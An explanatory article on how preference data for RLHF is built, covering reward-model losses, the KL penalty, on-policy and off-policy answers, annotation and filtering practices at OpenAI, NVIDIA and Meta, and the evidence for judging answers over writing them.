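# Preference data for RLHF: comparing a model's own answers or answers written by people

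## What is preference data, and who writes the answers being compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of answers. A model that has only learned to predict the next word of web text can continue almost any passage, but it often fails to do what a user asked. RLHF trains it towards answers that people prefer. The judgments used for this training are called preference data. Each record contains an instruction, two or more candidate answers, and a judgment by a person, called an annotator, of which answer is better. In any pair, the preferred answer is called the chosen answer and the other is called the rejected answer.

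In the standard method, a language model writes the answers being compared, often the same model that the comparisons will later train. People can also write them, and some datasets include both kinds. The choice matters because a comparison gives direct information only about the answers the annotator saw.

### One instruction through the three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, still presents them as the typical pipeline. One sample instruction in the InstructGPT paper asks for a short story about a bear who visits the beach, befriends a seal and then goes home.

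In the first step, an annotator writes the story for this instruction as a demonstration, an answer for the model to imitate. Researchers collect thousands of demonstrations for different instructions and use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives to each word of a demonstration, given the instruction and the words before it. The model can then write its own bear stories, which differ between runs because it draws each word from a probability distribution. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, which means a probability distribution over answers to an instruction.

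In the second step, researchers sample several bear stories from the policy. Suppose one leaves the bear stranded at the beach, one covers every event in a flat list, and one is a decent story. The annotator ranks them and writes nothing. A ranking of three stories yields three comparisons, one for each pair. The researchers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for an instruction and an answer instead of a next word.

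The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates a new bear story, and the reward model scores it in place of an annotator. A training algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Researchers can then sample from the improved policy, collect new comparisons and repeat the process. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

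### From comparisons to scores

Annotators say which answer is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, dates to 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

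P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring answer is predicted to win 73% of comparisons when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3.

To train the reward model, researchers look for scores that make the annotators' actual verdicts probable under the formula. For each comparison, the training loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. When annotators disagree, these pushes partly cancel. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer the first of two bear stories, the best-fitting gap between the stories' scores is about 1 point.

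The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Two stories with scores of 4 and 3 give the same prediction as two stories with scores of 104 and 103, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, however much is collected. Both answers in a comparison also belong to the same instruction, so adding a different constant to the scores for each instruction would not change any prediction. For example, if a bear story scores 4 and a piece of tax advice scores 3, the data include no comparison that tests that difference.

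Researchers therefore fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that demonstrations averaged 0. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and shifted the scores so that the reference answers, the human-written summaries that came with the dataset, averaged 0. The shift makes the scores easier to read but adds no information about quality.

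For the same reason, the chosen answer doesn't have to be good. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert stresses that it is only better than the alternatives shown. If both bear stories left out the seal, one of them would still be chosen.

A single score per answer is also a strong assumption about people's preferences. If A beats B by 1 point and B beats C by 1 point, the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. Real people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and Lambert lists this among several ways in which real preferences break the theory that justifies a single score. Many annotation forms also ask how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or more grades, but most teams discard that detail before training and keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

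### The KL penalty

A reward model is an estimate from a limited set of answers. If the third step maximised its score and nothing else, the policy could drift into text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as over-optimisation. The usual protection is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for an answer y to an instruction x is

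R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives the answer, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the initial supervised model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is called a KL penalty because the average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models.

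Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing to a single answer, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In some of the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked annotators to judge only its style.

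The best possible policy under this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Any constant added to all the scores cancels out, so the third step, too, depends only on score differences. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, a gap of 1 point multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. Training runs stop short of this optimum, but a small error in the reward model could still change the policy substantially.

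### Where a candidate answer can come from

A candidate answer can come from the current policy, an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the same model), another model, or a person. It can also be a model's answer that a person has edited.

Actual datasets use all five. Ouyang and colleagues sampled most of their candidate answers from supervised versions of their model and some from versions already trained with reinforcement learning. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, researchers generated answers with 17 models, paired answers from two different models for each instruction, and had three to five annotators judge each pair. Stiennon and colleagues combined summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and various baselines with the reference answers in one dataset. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes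 the use of edited answers. For tasks involving images, Meta drew answers from a pool of its best recent models and let annotators correct factual errors in the chosen answer. It also used a language model to introduce small errors into good answers, such as a changed object or a wrong calculation, to produce rejected ones.

In terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, researchers call answers sampled from the model being trained "on-policy" and all other answers "off-policy". Under the strict definition, only answers from the model's current version are on-policy, and they stop being so as training changes the model. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the current family of models, including recent checkpoints. Human-written answers are off-policy under either definition. Edited answers are harder to classify because the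 model may have written most of the words but didn't produce the finished text.

Whether an answer is on-policy or off-policy depends on which model is being trained, so the same text can carry both labels. *CroCo* (2026) reports experiments in which answers from the model aya-3B are on-policy data for training aya-3B and off-policy data for training another model, EuroLLM-9B. The label does not depend on the quality of the answer, so even an excellent answer from a stronger model is off-policy.

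### Two early examples

Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to work on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2019 two teams learned rewards from human judgments of text, using candidate answers from different sources.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used an existing set of ratings for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four written by automatic systems and one by a person. Five crowd workers had rated each summary separately on a three-point scale. The team turned the average ratings into up to ten pairs per article and found that a reward model trained on the pairs generally matched human judgment better than one trained to reproduce the ratings. The data was off-policy, because the summarisers they then trained with the learned reward had produced none of the rated text. In a small test on 20 articles, three readers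 preferred the new summaries for 75% of the articles, and preferred those from the same system trained on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer, for 15%.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators judge samples from the model they were training, a version of GPT-2. The annotators picked the best of four samples at a time, and the team fitted scores to these choices with a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula. 5,000 such choices were enough to train the model to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vivid style. Annotators preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for the cheerful style and 86% for the vivid style.

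The team also compared collecting all the data from the original model with collecting it continuously from the policy as it changed. The two methods did equally well for style. For summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the policy trained on continuously collected data 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 64% according to its results table. But continuous collection was hard to run and to check for quality, so the team recommended a compromise in which researchers collect a batch, train on it, then collect the next batch from the new policy.

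### Writing, judging, and whose answers

Human preference data records people's judgments of answers, though the name is easy to misread as meaning text that people wrote. Researchers collecting data from people decide whether those people will write answers or judge them. If they will judge, researchers also decide whose answers to show them.

| What people do | Who wrote the answers | What researchers obtain |
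|---|---|---|
| Write | The annotators | Demonstrations for SFT |
| Judge | The policy in training | On-policy comparisons |
| Judge | Other models | Off-policy comparisons |
| Judge | People and models | Comparisons that can set human text against model text |
| Judge | People | Comparisons between human-written answers |

The on-policy/off-policy distinction matters for the rows on judging. Lambert explains that it does not apply to demonstrations, because researchers train a base model directly on them and the SFT loss does not require comparing a better answer with a worse one.

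The last row is less common, but in it people contribute both the answers and the verdicts. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) treats these as two kinds of information. The answers show how people respond to an instruction, which is a probability distribution over texts, and the verdicts show which responses people like, which the paper represents as a score. These can differ, because people often write things that other people would not pick. When a model writes all the candidate answers, as in the bear example, the comparisons contain only people's verdicts, and the only human-written stories are the demonstrations from the first step.

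## How is a dataset built from a model's own answers?

Researchers collect instructions, sample several answers to each, ask annotators to rank or compare them, discard unusable judgments, and turn the rest into pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The annotation step can vary widely. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI usually had one annotator rank many answers to an instruction, whereas for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA had several annotators judge the same two answers.

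### Choosing the instructions

A reward model learns most about the kinds of request in its training data, so researchers try to collect instructions that resemble real use. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who tried early InstructGPT models in the Playground, a web page for testing OpenAI's models. Customers had seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so annotators wrote the first ones themselves. Some were for any task the annotator could think of, some included worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. The team trained a first model on demonstrations for these instructions, released it, and collected the instructions that customers gave it.

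The reward model's training set held 33,207 instructions, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from annotators. The team removed instructions that shared a long opening with another, took at most about 200 from any one customer, and filtered out personal information. It also kept each customer's instructions entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that a model couldn't score well on the test by having seen similar requests from the same customer. Of the instructions, 45.6% asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. Over 96% of OpenAI's data was in English.

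NVIDIA took instructions from two sets of ChatGPT conversations published by others. The coding and non-English instructions came from ShareGPT, which has about 90,000 conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023. The general and scientific instructions came from WildChat-1M, which has about a million conversations dating up to April 2024. The team sampled ShareGPT by language and WildChat-1M by topic and complexity, so that common types of request were not overrepresented.

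Many of these instructions came after ChatGPT had replied several times in a conversation. NVIDIA wanted no ChatGPT text in its data, so it had its own pool of models rewrite the earlier replies. Annotators saw the rewritten conversation and judged only the last answer.

### Sampling the answers

The dataset's builders next choose which models will answer and at what temperature, a setting that controls how random each choice of word is. At temperature T, the sampling program raises the probability of every possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 69% and 31%, and at a temperature of 0 the program always takes the more likely word.

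A single model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, so researchers who want several different answers need to raise the temperature or use more than one model. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA set the temperature to 0 and gave each instruction to two different models. NVIDIA later reused these answers for the preference dataset. The models ranged from about 2 billion to more than 300 billion parameters, and the larger ones answered more often. NVIDIA picked models that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms allowed commercial use.

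OpenAI took most of its answers from supervised versions of InstructGPT, probably in part because it needed a reward model before it could train its first PPO policy.

Researchers can also sample far more answers than anyone will judge and select a few to compare. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) built a Chinese dataset by collecting answers from 65 models for each instruction. Comparing every pair would have taken 2,080 judgments per instruction, so the team converted each answer into a vector representing its content, grouped the vectors into five clusters, and kept one answer from each, which left ten pairs. This selection keeps the candidates varied, but their proportions no longer match what any one model would produce.

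### Collecting the verdicts

InstructGPT's annotators worked on between 4 and 9 answers at a time. They first rated the overall quality of each answer separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers yield 6 comparisons and 9 yield 36. OpenAI chose ranking because it produced comparisons faster.

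Ranking answers is faster than judging each pair separately, but it forces the annotator to be consistent. Four answers form six pairs, and the six verdicts could come out in 64 different ways, only 24 of which fit a ranking without ties. A ranking therefore hides any circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It also doesn't record how much better one answer is than the next.

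NVIDIA's annotators compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The scale had no 0, so annotators could not call the answers equal, though they could mark both as invalid if both were too poor to compare. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) say in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the paper on NVIDIA's previous dataset, that they left out ties to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. OpenAI instead encouraged annotators to mark answers of similar quality as ties, then dropped the tied pairs before training.

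Wang and colleagues also had annotators score each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two answers got the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a preference that the scores alone don't show.

The written guidelines affect annotators' judgments as much as the format does. While collecting training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and it reversed that order for the final evaluations. It also told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this instruction is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

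The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* asked people judging code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those judgments picked the right program 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts. The team suggests that the difference in criteria may explain the low score.

Annotators may also favour an answer because of where it appears. In NVIDIA's earlier dataset, they preferred the second answer for 41.6% of instructions and the first for 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this was because people favoured the answer they had read last or because stronger models had supplied more of the second answers. Putting each pair of answers in random order would rule out the second explanation.

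### From a ranking to a training loss

Suppose an annotator ranks four bear stories A, B, C and D from best to worst. The reward model scores them 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, so it has B and C in the wrong order. The Bradley-Terry loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Chosen | Rejected | Score gap | Predicted chance that the chosen story wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |
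| A | C | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A | D | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| B | C | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| B | D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| C | D | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |

The six losses add up to 1.87, or 0.31 per pair, and the one reversed pair accounts for more than half of the total. Each pair pushes the chosen story's score up and the rejected story's score down, with a force equal to 1 minus the predicted chance. Story C gets a push of 0.27 downwards for losing to A, 0.62 downwards for losing to B, and 0.12 upwards for beating D, for a net push of 0.77 downwards. Story B's net push is 0.62 upwards, so training moves the scores of B and C towards the right order.

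Ouyang and colleagues write the loss for the whole dataset as

loss(θ) = −(1 / [K(K−1)/2]) × E[log sigmoid(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

Here θ is the reward model's weights, x is the instruction, y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and E is an average over the comparisons in the dataset. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs in a ranking. Without it, an instruction with 9 ranked answers would count six times as much as one with 4.

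The team first tried shuffling all the pairs together, treating each as a separate piece of data. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the particular answers in the training set at the expense of its predictions on new ones. This reward model overfitted quickly whenever it was trained on the same data more than once, and shuffling the pairs causes this repetition within the first pass. Story B, for example, appears in three different places and can change the weights three times. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears eight times.

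OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from an instruction together as one element of a batch, the group of examples that training processes before it changes the weights. The six pushes on the bear stories then combine into one update. Accuracy on held-out data improved considerably. The method also saves computation, because the reward model scores each of nine answers once and reuses those scores for all 36 pairs. A batch of 64 instructions could hold up to 2,304 comparisons.

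At 6 to 36 pairs each, 33,207 rankings would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed. Those totals overstate the evidence because all the pairs in a ranking come from one person's reading of one set of answers. The number of rankings is a better guide to the size of the dataset.

The loss can also use the strength of each preference, m, graded from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues tested two ways to do this. One subtracts m from the score gap, so a "much better" answer has to outscore the other by more. The other multiplies the ordinary loss by m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data. For a pair with a score gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin version is 2.13, and the multiplied version is 0.94.

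On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the ordinary and margin versions of the loss both reached 91.5% and the multiplied version reached 92.7%. The gain is small, and NVIDIA soon stopped using RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* criticises the benchmark because top models already scored above 95% and some of the right answers could be identified by their formatting. The team still kept the multiplied loss.

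### Choosing annotators and measuring agreement

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, and wrote answers to delicate instructions. The researchers also flagged and ranked the material themselves, and looked for people who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time, a cutoff they did not apply strictly. The researchers wrote the guidelines and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the resulting model reflects their own preferences as well as the annotators'. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

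These annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not visibly make annotators more consistent with each other, though OpenAI had designed it to find people who agreed with the researchers and could handle sensitive material.

To find out whether the reward model had learned the habits of particular people, the team split its annotators into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on annotators from the training groups and 69.6% on the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the model mostly learned preferences the annotators shared. But all five groups had passed the same screening, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would predict other people's choices.

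Disagreement among annotators limits how high such an accuracy can go. To estimate the limit, we can treat every judgment as a choice between two answers and define a perfect reward model as one that always predicts the majority's choice. If disagreement is spread evenly over the pairs, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that each annotator sides with the majority about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The perfect model would therefore match an individual annotator about 84% of the time. If people instead agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the others, it would match them only about 73% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model was well short of the 84% limit but close to the 73% one. OpenAI's data give little evidence about which limit is more realistic, because only one annotator judged most of the comparisons, to limit costs.

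### Filtering repeated judgments

NVIDIA paid three to five people to judge each pair in *HelpSteer3-Preference* independently. They came from a group of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions. Scale AI recruited annotators for general, scientific and coding instructions, and a company called Translated recruited them for languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge a language other than English. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

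Several annotators judged each pair, so the team could filter out disagreement before training. It first removed any pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgments closest to each other, discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points, and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. Pairs with a rounded average of 0 stayed in the published dataset, but the team did not train reward models on them.

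The first two rows below are examples from Wang and colleagues, who used the same rules for averaging and spread in the earlier dataset. The last two are hypothetical.

| Judgments | Closest three | Rounded average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Not needed | Discarded, because the three differ by 4 points |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0 | Not used for training |
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | Second answer chosen |
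| −3, −3, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | Second answer chosen |

In the earlier dataset, removing the 10% of pairs that exceeded the limit on spread and the 22% that averaged 0 left 7,118 pairs. Wang and colleagues measured agreement at each stage with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa. This statistic is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and the weighted form counts a large disagreement much more heavily than a small one. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.843 after the team removed outlying judgments and widely split pairs, and to 0.878 after it removed the pairs that averaged 0. The reported kappa for the newer dataset is 0.890 after the removal of outliers.

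The high figures result largely from the rules. Three judgments that differ by at most 2 points can fall on both sides of zero only if they are a mixture of −1s and 1s, and any such mixture averages out to 0. So for every pair that reaches training with three retained judgments, all three people preferred the same answer. The raw figure of 0.489 better indicates how much people agree on the direction and strength of a preference when researchers first ask them.

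Filtering can also remove real differences of opinion. In the last row of the table, two of five people thought the first answer was much better, but the final record shows only a slight preference for the second. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives two possible reasons for a wide split: the task was too subjective, or some annotators missed something important. Dropping a judgment makes sense if the annotator missed an error, but if people want different things, it removes their disagreement from the reward model's training data.

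Different groups of annotators can also use the same scale differently. In the newer dataset, judgments from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" on either side, while those from Translated's annotators cluster around no preference. The NVIDIA team suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or that the non-English instructions were easier and produced answers of more equal quality. In either case, a loss that uses preference strength would treat the firmer verdicts as stronger evidence.

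### Replacing the annotators with a model

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so many teams have a language model rank the answers. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. For their Chinese dataset, Jin and colleagues showed an AI annotator two answers at a time and asked it to score both for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. AI annotators often score an answer higher because of its position, so the team repeated every comparison with the order reversed, averaged the scores, and used the answer with the higher average as the chosen one. The team had also tried scoring answers one at a time, but the models often gave the same score to answers of slightly different quality.

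To check the results, three PhD students judged 300 of the pairs, and the team compared the students' judgments with those of six models, including GPT-4.

| Who is compared | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| A student and a model | 74.3% | 90.3% |
| Two models | 89.6% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 agreed with the three students 79%, 84% and 89% of the time, on average more often than the students agreed with each other. This does not make GPT-4 a better judge than the students, because anyone who stays close to the majority view tends to match individual people more often than those people match each other, as in the arithmetic for the perfect reward model. The high agreement between models is also hard to interpret, since they may share the same mistakes. If they do, a second model is a much weaker check on the first than a second person would be.

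The check was small. It covered one language, and the three students all had research interests in computer science, while the instructions covered 724 university subjects. The team collected judgments from the other models but used only GPT-4's for the final labels. GPT-4 had also written the instructions for these pairs, and the team always included one of its answers among the five candidates. GPT-4 was therefore judging its own work in four of every ten comparisons, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* cites evidence that GPT-4 prefers its own answers. Jin and colleagues warn of model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when models train on text from other models.

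An AI annotator's rankings can also be inconsistent. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers five times for each of 2,714 instructions in 62 languages. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first every time, and 20.2% of the bottom answers came last every time. GPT-4 ran at temperature 0, and the only deliberate changes between runs were the order of the answers and the order in which it had to discuss them. Much of the inconsistency probably came from these changes in order, a problem that reversing each pair is meant to reduce. The answers were also hard to rank because all seven came from strong models of the time, whereas the 65 models behind the Chinese dataset ranged from very small to very large.

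Devine then trained one model on all the data and another on the half that GPT-4 had ranked most consistently. The model trained on half the data did as well or better in five of six languages, though the judge in that test was another version of GPT-4.

Every AI annotator in these two experiments dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent. In 2025 NVIDIA still chose human specialists, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring them too, even though these companies had the strongest models.

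## Why have people judge answers instead of writing them?

Researchers usually give four reasons. Judging an answer takes less time than writing one, and people can recognise good answers that they could not have written. A model trained on demonstrations copies the weak ones along with the good ones, and the writers' skill limits how good it can get. Some of these reasons have better evidence than others, and the best-known early experiments did not compare writing and judging at equal cost.

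Meta makes all four points in its *Llama 2* report (2023). Many on the team at first preferred demonstrations, because a demonstration gives the model a target for every word, while a comparison gives it only one judgment. Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and trained a model on them, then checked 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with the model's. The model's answers were often competitive with the human ones, so Meta moved more of its effort to comparisons. It eventually collected over 1.4 million comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

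The check suggests that the model's answers were nearly as good as its writers' answers. But the check was small, Meta reports no win rate from it, and better writers might have raised the standard further. Meta found that the choice of annotation supplier could markedly affect the resulting model.

### How much time does judging save?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training reward models, reports that each comparison took annotators 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Prices for demonstrations are harder to find. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) takes its prices from earlier papers by Lee and colleagues, who paid $0.67 per human comparison, and by Kiela and colleagues, who estimated that a human-written example costs $0.50 to $1.00. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 1,500 comparisons or 1,000 to 2,000 demonstrations, so judging has no clear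 price advantage.

The estimate for demonstrations comes from a 2021 paper on benchmarks and is probably too low for chatbot training. Few people could write a good story or a working program for a dollar. If an annotator earns $15 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a bear story, the story costs $5.

Judging answers may save little time over writing them when the answers are short. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, each at most 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and this took thousands of annotator hours. If that means 2,000 to 5,000 hours, each comparison took about 2 to 5 minutes. Annotators had to write down what they understood from each summary and then read the original post. Someone who had just read the post could probably have written a summary in about the same time. Judging should save much more time on long answers, which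 take far longer to write than to read.

### Can people judge answers they could not write?

Meta compares judging text to judging art, since people who can't paint can still criticise a painting. A model may write an answer that even the best annotators would not have thought of, but they can still prefer it to a worse one. *Llama 2* also proposes that RLHF is the main reason language models can write better than annotators on some tasks. The evidence for this is thin. One of the two papers it cites, by Gilardi and colleagues, tested ChatGPT on labelling text, not writing it.

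Still, judging answers could improve a model without anyone writing a better answer. Suppose imitation has made a model exactly as good as its writers. Its answers vary in quality, and the better of two random samples falls, on average, at the 67th percentile of all its answers, while the best of four falls at the 80th. If training makes the model's typical answer as good as the ones people pick, the model becomes better than its writers, and researchers can repeat the process with the improved model.

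Errors in judging reduce the gain. If an annotator picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, no matter how much the answers differ in quality, the chosen answers average only the 58th percentile.

Judging also gets harder as the answers improve. When Stiennon and colleagues compared a supervised model's summary with a human reference summary, the researchers agreed about 80% of the time. When both summaries came from the same policy trained with feedback, they agreed only about 65% of the time. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, but discussion uses some of the time that judging is supposed to save. Similarly, Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when the annotators had called one answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

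In these examples people could at least read and understand both answers. Stiennon and colleagues say that evaluating answers is still an open problem for tasks where people can't easily do it, and they suggest training models to help. Being able to appreciate good writing won't help annotators much if they can't tell whether a proof is valid.

### What does a model learn from weak demonstrations?

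Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every demonstration. The training loss is lowest when the model produces each kind of answer as often as it appears in the demonstrations. If a tenth of the demonstrations are careless, the best-fitting model writes carelessly a tenth of the time.

Comparisons can reduce that share. Suppose a reward model scores careless answers 2 points below careful ones, and β, the size of the KL penalty, is 1. The best policy under the penalised reward then gives careless answers only 1.5% of the time. Meta argues that comparisons suit the way people work, because even skilled annotators write very differently from one another but vary less when they compare two answers.

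Researchers can also deal with rare bad demonstrations without collecting comparisons, either by filtering the demonstrations or by sampling from the model at a temperature of 0 so that it follows the most common patterns. Stiennon and colleagues did both with their supervised models. They removed reference summaries shorter than 24 tokens, which their reward model later rated as worse on average, and used a temperature of 0 in the final evaluations. So occasional bad summaries in the training data are unlikely to explain much of the supervised models' disadvantage in that study.

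Filtering out a few bad examples doesn't help when most of the demonstrations have the same fault. The team also studied a standard dataset of news articles, whose reference summaries come from the highlights on news sites. Annotators gave these summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave the first three sentences of each article 6.23. Although the three sentences were longer, they still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length.

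The researchers looked at 20 cases in which annotators had strongly preferred the three sentences to the reference summary. The reference summary left out a key point in 13 of them and included information that was not in the article in 10. Journalists often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. A model that imitated these summaries perfectly would do no better than a program that copied the opening of each article.

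This is a problem with borrowed text more than with human writing in general. Annotators can avoid these faults if they have clear instructions for writing demonstrations, but researchers then have to pay for the writing.

Meta also argues that the skill of the best annotators caps what a model can learn from demonstrations. But a model that matches its demonstrations exactly would be closer in skill to the average annotator than to the best, because it imitates all of them. It could still outperform any single annotator across many subjects, since it can combine what they all know.

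### Early results

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often annotators preferred each model's summary to the reference summary. Annotators preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The rate was about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback.

Length explains part of this. The feedback models had learned to write summaries close to the upper length limit, and longer summaries can cover more of a post. To adjust for length, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted annotators' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then calculated the preference for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the larger feedback model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its gap with the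 supervised model of the same size.

Annotators also rated summaries separately on a seven-point scale. They gave the top mark to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the reference summaries.

The improvement carried over to news articles, which none of the Reddit models had trained on. The larger feedback model scored 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model. A model of the same size trained on the news highlights scored 5.40, and its summaries were about twice as long as the feedback model's.

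Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much wider range of instructions. Annotators ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a prompt of worked examples, then the supervised model, and the model trained with PPO highest. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, and to the largest supervised model about 73% of the time.

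The study's most famous result is that annotators preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. This shows the value of the whole training procedure, including the demonstrations, because GPT-3 was trained on neither kind of human data. The 73% figure is more relevant to the choice between writing and judging. Little work went into the prompt, which came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones.

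### What the early results do not prove

In both studies, the feedback model started from a supervised model and used more human labour. Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models on over 110,000 summaries that Reddit users had written for free. The feedback models used those summaries and tens of thousands of paid comparisons. At OpenAI two years later, annotators wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 instructions and then ranked answers to about 33,000 instructions.

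The results therefore show that comparisons can improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations, but not that they help more than spending the same hours on more or better demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required spending a similar amount of annotator time on high-quality demonstrations, which they call "prohibitively expensive".

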